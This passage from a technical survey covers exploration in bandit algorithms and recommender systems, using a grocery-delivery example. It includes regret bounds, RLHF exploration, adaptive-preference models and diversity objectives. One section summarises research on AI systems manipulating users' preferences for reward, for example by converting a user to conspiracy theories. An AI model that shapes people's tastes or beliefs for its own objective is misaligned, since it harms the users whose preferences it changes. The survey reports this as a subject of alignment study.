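| 2 successes in 5 | 1/3 | 2.32 | 0.18 |

UCB tries the third option next. If that option kept succeeding 40 percent of the time, UCB would try it about 160 times before going back to the first. Thompson sampling explores less persistently. In Ruth's case, it would serve fish with probability 1/2 in the first week, but with probability only 1/28 after three failures in a row. However, it ignores how long she will stay, so it would still serve fish with probability 1/2 in the first week if that dinner were her last.

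Both methods can also miss options that are useful mainly for what they reveal. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes a case with 100 options in which the first never gives the highest reward but is the quickest way to learn about the others. Many bandit algorithms pass over it because they score options only by how good each might be. Similarly, the service might learn more about Ruth from one plate with small tastes of six kinds of fish than from six weeks of full meals, even if that plate would be nobody's favourite dinner.

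### How much regret is unavoidable

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that even the best algorithms have to go on paying for exploration. Slivkins gives a simple form of their result for options that succeed or fail. It applies to any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than any power of time. Once $t$ is large enough,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \ge C \ln t, \qquad C = \sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0} \frac{\mu^*(1-\mu^*)}{\Delta(a)}$$

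where $\Delta(a)$ is how far option $a$ falls short of the best one. If two options pay 0.7 and 0.5 and the learner starts out knowing neither number, $C$ is 1.05, so this minimum rises by about 2.4 each time the number of rounds grows tenfold. Regret keeps growing because an option that looks worse may just have been unlucky, so the learner has to go back to it now and then. UCB matches this logarithmic growth up to a constant factor.

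Regret can also grow with the size of the catalogue. For any algorithm, there is some problem on which regret is at least of the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, so four times as many options can double it. The hardest problems have options that are nearly equally good. To tell apart two options whose success rates differ by $\epsilon$, a learner needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ trials. That is about 25 trials for a difference of 0.2 and about 2,500 for a difference of 0.02, which would take 48 years at one trial each Friday. Ruth's own responses can therefore reveal only large differences in her tastes. For smaller differences, the service has to use evidence from other dishes or other people.

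### Learning from similar dishes and other people

A contextual bandit sees a user's features before it picks an option. In the linear version, each pairing of a user with an option has a list of features $\phi$, and the expected reward is $\phi^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ contains one unknown weight per feature. Su and colleagues describe a Bayesian form of it. After $t$ responses with rewards $r_s$, the learner computes

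$$A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \phi_s\phi_s^\top, \qquad \hat\beta_t = A_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\phi_s r_s$$

For a new pairing, the expected reward then has posterior mean $\phi^\top\hat\beta_t$ and posterior variance $\sigma^2\phi^\top A_t^{-1}\phi$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single response, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the learner initially assumes that the weights are near zero. The matrix $A_t$ records how much evidence the learner has about each combination of features.

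Suppose a dish has two features, oily and fresh. Tinned sardines have the features (1, 0) and fresh mackerel has (1, 1). Ruth has had sardines fifty times with an average reward of 0.6, and $\lambda$ is 1. The estimated weight is 0.59 for oily and 0 for fresh, so both dishes have a predicted reward of 0.59 and the two tie under a greedy rule. But the variance is $\sigma^2/51$ for sardines and 52 times as large for mackerel, because there is no evidence on how she responds to freshness. Linear UCB adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each prediction and picks the mackerel, while Thompson sampling draws from the two distributions and picks it about half the time.

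In a large system, these sums usually run over all users. The variance for Ruth and mackerel can then be small because thousands of other people have eaten mackerel. Su and colleagues take $\phi$ from the last layer of a neural network, a method that increased the number of satisfied daily users in a live trial. They found higher uncertainty for new and unpopular videos, but about equal uncertainty for very active and less active users. This is therefore mainly item exploration, which isn't aimed at a person's unknown tastes.

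### Testing a new policy on old records

A designer may want to know how a different policy would have done before trying it on anyone. Old records can answer this if the old system chose partly at random and saved the probability of each choice. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, estimates the average reward of a new policy $\pi$ from $n$ records as

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

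where $x_i$ describes the user, $a_i$ is what the old system offered, $p_i$ is the probability with which it did so, and $r_i$ is the reward. Suppose the service served fish with probability 1/10 each week for 100 weeks. Ruth had ten fish dinners and enjoyed six. To evaluate a policy of serving fish every week, each fish dinner counts ten times and each chicken dinner counts for nothing, which gives $(6 \times 10)/100 = 0.6$.

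The estimate gets noisier as fish dinners get rarer. With a probability of 1/100, there would be about one fish dinner in the record, and that dinner would move the estimate from 0 to 1. With a probability of zero, there would be none, and the formula would give 0 however much Ruth might have loved fish. Her purchases from before the delivery service came are a record with zero probability of fish.

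Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling produce usable records because they randomize their choices. UCB also explores, but its past data usually determine which option it picks, so its records are much harder to reuse in this way.

### When varied users make exploration free

Deliberate exploration can be hard to justify, for example when a doctor thinks it unethical to give a patient a treatment that doesn't look best for that patient. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, show that such exploration is sometimes unnecessary. With two options and a linear model, a greedy system gives each user the option that looks better for them. If users are varied enough, the group receiving each option always contains a wide range of people, whatever the current estimates are. The system therefore learns about both options without deliberate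 exploration, and its regret grows only logarithmically.

Their condition, covariate diversity, may not hold, and a designer may not be able to tell in advance. They therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts out greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if they aren't. Some evidence suggests that greedy systems often do well. Bastani and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues compared bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets, and the greedy one beat a wide range of others on more than 400 of them. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that a very large catalogue can also help, because a greedy system does some exploring as a side effect when there are enough options.

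The result is less reassuring for constrained users. It assumes that a person's tastes follow from features available to the system, so it covers what people with Ruth's features tend to enjoy but not how her tastes differ from theirs. Slivkins and colleagues also find that a greedy system can fail despite variety among users if their features vary in too few ways.

### When one group's presence makes another explore

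*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) asks whether exploration can burden one group because another is present. Its example is a service that gives driving directions to people who must cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but 5 percent of the minority can reach both.

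If the service uses the linear version of UCB, it quickly learns about the top bridge from the majority. It therefore sends the minority, who can take either bridge, over the bottom one to learn about it. If the top bridge is better, the minority's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, whereas it would have stayed below a constant without the majority. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence likewise helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come close, in both cases, to the better of the outcomes with and without the majority.

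The harm in this example is small. The two bridges differ by only $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.001 with a million users. About 2,500 of those users have a choice, and together they lose at most 2.5. Still, the example shows that more data can make some people worse off, and that the whole loss can fall on one user in 400. The users here vary little, and Raghavan and colleagues show that a greedy system almost eliminates this harm when users are sufficiently varied.

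### Users who can say no

So far the service has decided what people get, but most platforms can only recommend. A user who expects 0.5 from chicken and 0.4 from fish will turn down the fish. Kremer, Mansour and Perry, and later Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, studied how a platform can explore when each user follows a recommendation only if it looks best to her.

One method relies on users not knowing whether they are the ones exploring. Suppose 100 similar people each order one dinner without knowing their place in the queue. The service recommends fish to the first ten, and to the other ninety only if those ten dinners show that fish yields 0.7. Everyone knows this plan. A person who is recommended fish has an 18 percent chance of being one of the first ten. Her expected reward is 0.645, which is more than chicken yields, so she should accept. With fewer than twenty people in the queue,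 she should refuse. The break-even point is the same as before because the later diners' gains again have to make up for the losses from the first ten dinners.

The plan would fail if people could see that they were among the first ten. It also assumes that users and the service start with the same beliefs about fish. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) aims to drop this assumption but still requires users to be uncertain about their place in the sequence. Payments are a more open alternative, which *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) lists alongside partial disclosure of data. In this example, a discount worth slightly more than 0.1 per dinner would be enough.

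Users may explore too little even when they stay long enough to benefit from what they learn. Suppose each user stays ten weeks, chooses her own dinners, and reads the reviews of everyone before her. The first user will try fish. If that dinner disappoints her, the chance that fish is the good kind falls to 1/4, and another trial isn't worthwhile for anyone who will stay only ten weeks. Even if fish is the good kind, the first dinner disappoints three times in ten, and then nobody tries it again. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, prove that such failures are typical in a model of this kind for any fixed length of stay. They conclude that someone outside the group still has to encourage exploration.

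### Language models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, training can't add the ones that would be most informative, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns and people compare those. But if it almost never writes a certain kind of answer, people have little chance to judge whether that kind is better.

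A model's answers usually vary because it picks its words with some randomness, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls passive exploration. Xie and colleagues introduced a more active method, exploratory preference optimisation, in 2024. It starts from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without building a separate model of the reward, and adds a bonus that encourages the model to try answers whose value is uncertain, much as UCB does for options.

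Later work has tried to make this more efficient. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration* notes that earlier guarantees allowed regret to grow exponentially with some of the model's parameters, and proposes a way of choosing answers to compare that makes the growth only polynomial. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues the work on bonuses, which, according to the paper, most methods of this type add to a direct preference objective. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) treats diverse answers as exploration and high-quality answers as exploitation, and switches between them during training. The switching point depends on the preference model that judges the answers. If those judgments come from people unlike Ruth, more varied answers will reveal more about what the judges like, but not necessarily about what she would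 like.

### Outside the catalogue

Regret compares a learner only with the best option it could have picked. In the bridge example, people who can reach just one bridge have no regret by definition, however bad their journey is. Slivkins describes a model in which options are sometimes unavailable, and it also compares the learner with the best option available at the time. A shop that sold no fish could therefore serve Ruth for the rest of her life with zero regret.

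Even when an option is in the catalogue, its reward may measure something other than taste. Suppose Ruth would want the service's fish on 70 percent of Fridays, but can afford it on only one Friday in seven. She then buys it on 10 percent of Fridays, as the service would expect of someone who dislikes fish. Her record would be the same if she could always afford fish but her family let her choose the dinner only one week in seven. Ten trials would establish that the average reward for fish is 0.1, and the service would go back to chicken.

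Including the price as a feature helps only if the price varies enough to show its effect. The basic theory also assumes that rewards stay fixed, so a good algorithm offers a poorly performing option less and less often. If the price fell, or Ruth's income rose, the service might take a long time to offer her fish again.

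## Models of users whose tastes are learned or changed by trying

Standard bandit algorithms assume that a person's tastes stay fixed and that the system can observe how much she enjoyed each option. Both assumptions may be false for Ruth. When the grocery delivery service sends her fish, only she knows how much she liked it, and she may need several dinners to be sure. Eating fish every week may also make her like it more. Some theorists have modelled users who are still learning their tastes, and others have modelled users whose tastes change with what they see or try.

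### A user who is still finding out

In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the user suggests an option each round, based on what she has had before and how much she liked it. The system sees her suggestion and decides which option she gets. She experiences the reward, but the system never observes it. For example, when Ruth asks for a dinner each Friday, the service may send a different one, and it then sees only her next request, not how much she liked the meal.

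This is easy if Ruth already knows her tastes and only slips now and then. Suppose she prefers fish, and each week asks for fish with probability 0.7 and chicken with probability 0.3. The service can simply send whatever she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret of this rule stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*}-\sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

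Here $f_i$ is the chance that she suggests option $i$, and the star marks the best option. If fish is better by 0.2, the limit is about 2.4. An ordinary bandit algorithm has no such limit, because it has to keep giving up reward to explore. Ruth's own knowledge makes that exploration unnecessary.

The same rule can fail if she is still learning. Suppose Ruth knows that she enjoys chicken half the time, but not that she would enjoy fish 70 percent of the time. She is a greedy learner, so she asks for whichever has the better average so far, and she starts with fish. There is a 30 percent chance that she doesn't enjoy the first fish dinner. If she doesn't, her average for fish is zero, and she asks for chicken the next week. If the service breaks ties in favour of her latest request, it sends chicken from then on, and she has an average of 0.2 fewer enjoyable dinners a week than she would with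 fish. Each new request for chicken looks like more evidence that she prefers it.

Scheduled exploration fixes this. The service reserves some weeks for each option in advance, makes those weeks rarer over time without ever ending them, and otherwise sends her most frequent request. For example, it could reserve weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for fish, which is 10 of the first 100 weeks and 31 of the first 1,000. Her average for fish approaches 0.7, and she starts asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret then falls to zero, provided she asks most often for whatever has the best average so far. The service can be slow to adapt, though. If she had asked for chicken for 100 weeks before changing her mind, it would switch to fish only after she had requested fish about 100 times.

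A user who learns less well on her own can be easier to help. Suppose Ruth follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift: she asks for the same dinner again if she enjoyed it and for the other one if she didn't. On her own, she would eat chicken three weeks in eight and lose an average of 0.075 a week forever. But each request reveals whether she enjoyed the previous dinner, so the service can work out every reward and run any bandit algorithm. Together they can do as well as the best learner who sees the rewards directly.

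Chan and colleagues also simulated games with four options and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to help each kind of learner, and separately trained one to help a user who knows her tastes and only makes random slips. These are the changes in total reward compared with no help:

| How the user learns | Helper has the right model of her | Helper assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
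| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A variant of UCB with some random choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help based on the wrong assumption left four of the five learners worse off than no help. With the right model, the win-stay, lose-shift user had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. With help, regret was lower when the user's first five choices carried more information about which option was best (correlation −0.82). All of these users were simple algorithms, and people may learn in other ways.

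Even a helper that knows how a user chooses may not add much. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a user who dislikes risk and a helper that corrects for it. Average return rose from 82.0 to 84.1 where the risky option was better, a gain just short of statistical significance, but fell from 161.4 to 159.2 where the user's caution happened to help.

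### What her choices leave out

Many platforms record only whether a user accepts a recommendation. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who refuses an option only when her experience makes her confident that another is better. She may accept something just because she is unsure about it, so her refusals are more informative than her acceptances. To find her best option with error probability at most $\delta$, the system needs on the order of $1/\delta$ recommendations, compared with $\log(1/\delta)$ if it observed her rewards. Cutting the risk of error from 1 percent to 0.01 percent therefore takes about 100 times as many recommendations, compared with about twice as many if her rewards were observed.

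Her refusals can also be mistaken. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the user judges an option well only if she has tried similar ones. If Ruth has rarely eaten fish, she may turn down a fish dinner she would have loved, and so miss the chance to find out. Yao and colleagues prove that a system can still learn from such a user, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{1/2+\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is larger if she learns more slowly. At $\gamma = 1/2$ the guarantee is worthless, because it allows regret to grow in proportion to time.

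*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that only watches a user whose average regret shrinks to zero. An observer can predict her best option well by assuming it is whatever she chose last, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she likes each option. Once Ruth has settled on fish, her choices look the same whether she finds chicken slightly worse or much worse, so they can't supply the strengths of attitude that Bykvist's account of well-being requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can recover these strengths if the user keeps choosing every option some of the time, in proportions that depend on how much she likes each one.

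In all of these models, the user has a fixed taste to find. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round, but only along a path fixed before the game begins. It proves that, without that restriction, there are fundamental limits to learning how to help.

### Menus that change the person choosing

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a user whose preferences depend on what she has chosen before. In each round, a recommender shows her a menu $K$ of $k$ items from a catalogue of $n$, and she picks one. The probability that she picks item $i$ is

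$$p_i = \frac{s_i(v)}{\sum_{j \in K} s_j(v)}$$

where $v$ is her memory vector, which lists the share of her past choices that went to each item. The score $s_i(v)$ measures how attractive item $i$ is to someone with that history. The recommender starts out not knowing how the scores depend on $v$.

Suppose Ruth has had eight chicken dinners, one fish dinner and one lentil dinner, and that each dish's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of her past dinners. If the service offers chicken and fish, she picks fish with probability 0.19. If she picks it, fish's share rises from 1/10 to 2/11, and the probability rises to 0.26 the next time she sees the same menu.

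The reward in this model belongs to the recommender. It might be advertising revenue or watch time, and it can change arbitrarily from round to round. Regret therefore measures what the platform loses, and Ruth's tastes matter only because they affect what she picks.

Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall per round against the best fixed menu policy shrinks to zero, even if it knows exactly how the user's preferences respond to her history. This is because some policies earn their rewards late and require an early commitment. Suppose a music service earns nothing for 500 rounds, and after that earns money either only from jazz or only from metal. The listener readily picks a genre only if it makes up most of her history. If the service had offered the right genre from the start, she would readily pick it by round 501. But the service has to guess,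 and if it guesses wrong, it needs another 500 rounds to bring the right genre up to even half of her history.

They therefore compare the recommender with an easier benchmark, which includes only the mixes of choices that the recommender could produce whatever the user's history. If the user always stays fairly willing to pick every item, the benchmark includes nearly all sufficiently varied mixes. Varied recommendations help by keeping the user from forming habits that are hard to reverse. Against this benchmark, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so average regret roughly halves when the game is 16 times as long.

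The algorithm first offers menus that keep the user's history of choices close to an even mix, and estimates her scores from what she picks. It must then use her behaviour near that mix to predict her behaviour after any other history. Testing very different histories directly would take too long, because her memory counts every past choice, so each new choice shifts it less as it grows.

So diversity makes the recommender's problem tractable, but the proof doesn't show that variety is good for Ruth or that it reveals what she likes. The proof also requires every item's score to stay above some minimum. With menus of five from a catalogue of 1,000, a minimum of 0.025 is enough for the estimation stage. A constrained user may not meet this condition. If Ruth can't afford fish, she will never pick it from any menu, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

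Diversity is less necessary in later work. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) considers users whose older choices fade from memory and who generally like things more as they become familiar. A recommender can then compete with almost any mix of items, including one dominated by the items with the highest reward. The minimum score can be tiny but must be above zero. This is a better guarantee for the platform, but it also means such users are easy to steer.

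*Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) treats this kind of steering as a control problem. The key condition is that the recommender can keep the user's state where it is or move it to any nearby state. If the user's response to recommendations is also known, the recommender's regret against the best fixed state grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

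### Familiarity, surprise and habituation

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for three findings from psychology about how experience changes liking. As in matrix factorisation, one list of numbers describes the user's tastes at time $t$ ($\pi_t$), another describes the item she is shown ($v_t$), and together they predict her rating.

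The mere-exposure effect is that people tend to like things more as they encounter them more often. In the model, each exposure moves her tastes a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the item:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.1, seven exposures to the same item close just over half the gap. Habituation works differently. Pleasure fades with time, so her tastes drift back to a baseline $\bar\pi$ whatever the system recommends:

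$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(\bar\pi - \pi_t)$$

The remaining formula covers reactions to surprise. The user's tastes move towards an item that is better than her recent experience led her to expect, and away from one that is worse.

Curmei and colleagues also report the size of these effects in experiments. In one experiment with product images, each additional exposure raised attractiveness ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song. These results show that both effects exist, but most of the experiments lasted minutes or days, so they are weak evidence about what someone will like in a year.

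In simulations with the mere-exposure formula, ratings stayed fairly steady even as the user's tastes wandered. With the surprise formula, ratings swung up and down, because a run of good recommendations raised the user's expectations until the same content disappointed her. Curmei and colleagues found no sign of such swings in the psychological literature, so their surprise formula may be wrong. They did not test any of the models on a real platform. The models also treat seeing an item and consuming it as the same thing, and assume that people already have preferences about items they have never seen.

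Curmei and colleagues then simulated a recommender that showed only items in the direction in which the user's tastes were already moving. When mere exposure made users like items more, this recommender achieved higher ratings and more variety than the rule optimal for fixed tastes. It got the extra variety by continually changing what the user liked, so a system can score high on variety without serving the user's existing tastes well.

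### Systems that gain by changing people

If recommendations can change tastes, a system may do better by making someone easier to please than by satisfying her current tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by extending a standard model of sequential decisions to include the person's "cognitive state" $\theta$, which is everything that affects how she evaluates outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

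In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences will leave him alone, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned those preferences, in which case it will keep him one.

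A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from those preferences. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. A short-sighted system has no incentive to convert Bob, but it may show people clickbait that later makes them trust it less. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged influence people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Under this rule, a system could not move Maya to the city, because she rates city life lower while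 she lives in the village.

The same standard could forbid ordinary exploration. Ruth currently expects to like fish less than chicken. If those expectations count as part of her reward function, every fish dinner is worse than doing nothing, but if they are only beliefs about a taste she already has, trial dinners can be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in reward, but they note that current methods of learning rewards mix the two.

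*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants target the user's currently inferred preferences, and so miss later changes in the user or in society. *Constructive Alignment* adds that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. But updating a model of the user every week would still not show whether the system's own recommendations had informed the user about their tastes or changed them.

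### Telling discovery from formation

Taste discovery and taste formation can produce exactly the same rise in choice. Suppose the service puts a free sample of fish in every delivery to 100 people, none of whom buys fish at the start. In a world of pure discovery, 60 of them would like fish but don't know it. Each week, a tenth of those who haven't yet tried the sample do so, and anyone who likes it buys fish every week from then on. In a world of pure formation, nobody has a hidden taste for fish. Seeing it each week moves everyone's chance of buying it a tenth of the way towards 0.6. In both worlds, the expected share of people who buy fish after $n$ weeks is

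$$0.6\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

This gives 31 percent after seven weeks and 53 percent after twenty. More customers would make the estimate of this curve more precise but not show which world produced it.

Individual records help here. After twenty weeks of discovery, about 53 people buy fish every week and the rest never do. After twenty weeks of formation, everyone buys it about half the time. Real people are less tidy, and both processes may affect the same person, so it is useful to look for several kinds of evidence:

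| Observation | Expected with discovery | Expected with formation |
|---|---|---|
| Response to dose | Most of the change comes with the first few informative trials | Further exposures keep adding to liking, though by less each time |
| A disappointing first trial | Interest falls | Interest can still rise with more exposure |
| Seeing the option without trying it | Little change, unless it conveys useful information | Liking rises |
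| Withdrawal of exposure | The new preference lasts | The new preference may fade |
| Trying both options in different orders | Both groups end up with similar preferences | Preferences depend on the latest or most frequent exposure |

The response to dose is the weakest of these by itself, because discovery can be gradual too. A second enjoyable fish dinner would still raise Ruth's estimate of how much she likes fish, though by less than the first, and mere exposure also has its largest effects early. An experimenter would learn more by randomising the number of trials and asking Ruth after each one whether she enjoyed it. With discovery, her interest should rise or fall with her enjoyment, whereas mere exposure can raise her interest whether or not she enjoys the fish.

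A single bad dinner is ambiguous too, because someone who later comes to like fish may just have been unlucky the first time. People who have had three bad dinners in a row are a better test, because they are much less likely to have just been unlucky. If most of them came to like fish after more exposure, discovery would be a poor explanation. They might still have learned to cook it better, so the experimenter would need to measure cooking skill or serve everyone the same prepared meal.

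An experiment that separates seeing a food from tasting it would address the gap in the models of Curmei and colleagues. One group could see fish in every delivery without being able to try it, while another tried it once and then never saw it again. A lasting change only in the second group would favour discovery over mere exposure. Drawing attention to the fish might also help distinguish the two. Doing something similar in the product experiment greatly weakened the effect of mere exposure, but drawing attention should make people more likely to notice and try something they would like.

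Withdrawal is better at ruling out pure discovery than at confirming it. If Ruth stops buying fish once the samples end, although its price and availability haven't changed, the samples probably didn't just reveal a stable taste. But if she keeps buying it, the samples may still have formed the taste. In the mere-exposure formula, tastes stay where exposure left them until other items shift them, and each fish dinner she buys is a further exposure. Her tastes return to a baseline without new exposure only if the model also includes habituation.

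People who have tried both options can help distinguish discovery from formation only if they didn't choose the order themselves. Otherwise, those who tried fish last may be the ones who were reluctant to begin with. An experimenter could randomly assign half the group to eat fish for a month and then chicken for a month, and the other half to do the reverse, then let everyone choose freely. If each half preferred the food it had eaten most recently, that would suggest formation, or at least a temporary habit. If both halves preferred the same food, discovery would be more plausible, though equal exposure could also have formed the same taste in both.

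## Serendipity and diversity objectives, and their tests before deployment

An experiment that assigns people different dinners for months is slow and expensive, so designers of recommenders usually start by adding a formula that rewards variety or surprise. They test it on records of past choices or on simulated users before any real person sees the recommendations.

### Novelty, diversity, unexpectedness and serendipity

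Suppose the grocery delivery service is about to show Ruth the five dinners below. So far, 70 percent of her dinners from the service have been chicken and 30 percent vegetarian. Each score is the model's prediction of how much she would like that dinner.

| Dinner | Score | Has she heard of it? | Would she expect the service to suggest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
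| Chicken curry | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken tagine | 0.80 | No | Yes, it is another chicken dish |
| Lentil soup | 0.60 | Yes, from childhood | No |
| Baked hake | 0.40 | No | No |

*Cube Interestingness* (2022) summarises definitions by Kaminskas and Bridge. A novel item is one the user didn't know about, so the tagine and the hake are novel. An unexpected item is relevant but differs from what the user expected the system to recommend. It doesn't have to be novel, so the lentil soup counts. A serendipitous item is novel, surprising and relevant. Only the hake could be all three, and only if Ruth turns out to like it.

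Diversity is a property of the whole list, commonly measured as the average dissimilarity between pairs of items. Suppose a list of five dinners ranks three chicken dishes above hake and lentils. Any two chicken dishes have a similarity of 0.9, chicken and hake 0.3, chicken and lentils 0.2, and lentils and hake 0.1. If dissimilarity is 1 minus similarity, the whole list has a diversity of 0.57, but the top three dinners have a diversity of only 0.1.

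Researchers use terms such as serendipity inconsistently. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that Kotkov and colleagues examined eight definitions of serendipity alone. The measures can also miss what matters to a particular person. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes one measure that treats an item as novel if few people have interacted with it. By that measure, hake isn't novel if it sells well elsewhere, even though it is new to Ruth. The primer also describes a simple serendipity measure, which counts a novel item only if the user's test records show that it is relevant to her. Ruth's records contain no hake, so recommending it would add nothing to the score even if she loved it.

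### Formulas that reward variety

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, to reduce repetition in search results and summaries. MMR builds a list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item $i$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, r_i - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S} s_{ij}$$

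where $r_i$ is the item's relevance score, $S$ is the list so far, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, Ruth's list starts with roast chicken, which has the highest score. The later steps are:

| Dinner | Value at step 2 | Value at step 3 | Value at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken curry | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025, added |
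| Chicken tagine | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Lentil soup | 0.20, added | | |
| Baked hake | 0.05 | 0.05, added | |

The new order is roast chicken, lentil soup, hake, curry and tagine. The diversity of the top three rises from 0.1 to 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the order would not change.

The hake moves up only because the model scored it at 0.4. If the lack of fish in Ruth's record had led the model to score it at 0.1, MMR would have left it in last place. It might not even have been a candidate for re-ranking. In the studies that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed in *Calibrated Recommendations*, systems most often re-ranked only the 100 highest-scoring items. Such a system would exclude hake before re-ranking if 100 other dinners outscored it.

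A determinantal point process, or DPP, scores a whole set of items at once. In a common version, the score of a set $S$ is

$$\det(L_S), \qquad L_{ij} = r_i\, r_j\, s_{ij}, \qquad s_{ii} = 1$$

For two items this equals $r_i^2 r_j^2 (1 - s_{ij}^2)$, so a pair of identical items scores zero. Roast chicken with lentil soup scores 0.28, roast chicken with hake 0.118, and roast chicken with curry 0.111. The pair with hake scores slightly higher than the pair with curry, even though hake's relevance score is less than half of curry's. If hake's relevance score were 0.1, its pair would score only 0.007.

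Finding the best set of items is computationally hard, as *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) explains, so systems usually add items greedily. Chen, Zhang and Zhou made greedy selection fast enough for large services in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017), and a live test supported their method.

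Entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over categories:

$$H = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g$$

Here $q_g$ is the share of the list in category $g$. Ruth's original top three dinners are all chicken, so their entropy is 0. After MMR, the top three come from three categories and have the maximum entropy for three items, about 1.58. Entropy doesn't measure relevance, so three dinners that Ruth would hate could score just as well.

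Some systems score unexpectedness directly. *A Serendipitous Recommendation System Considering User Curiosity* (Xu and Matsumura, 2025) gives each item a score of $(1-c)$ times its usefulness plus $c$ times its unexpectedness, where $c$ is the user's estimated curiosity. The estimate is based on how varied the user's recent tastes are and how far they differ from the user's long-term tastes. This could work badly for someone whose local shop sold the same few foods every week, because they would appear incurious and the system would keep recommending familiar things.

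Adding the two scores also lets a very surprising item rank highly even if it is useless to the user. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* avoids this by multiplying surprise by the user's actual rating, but that rating exists only after the user has tried the item.

### Calibration to the old mix

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A system that knows only these proportions predicts her next genre most accurately by always guessing romance, which is right 70 percent of the time. Guessing each genre in proportion to her past viewing is right only 58 percent of the time. Optimising for accuracy can therefore remove all action films from her recommendations. Steck proposes calibration, which makes the mix of genres in the recommendations match the mix in her history.

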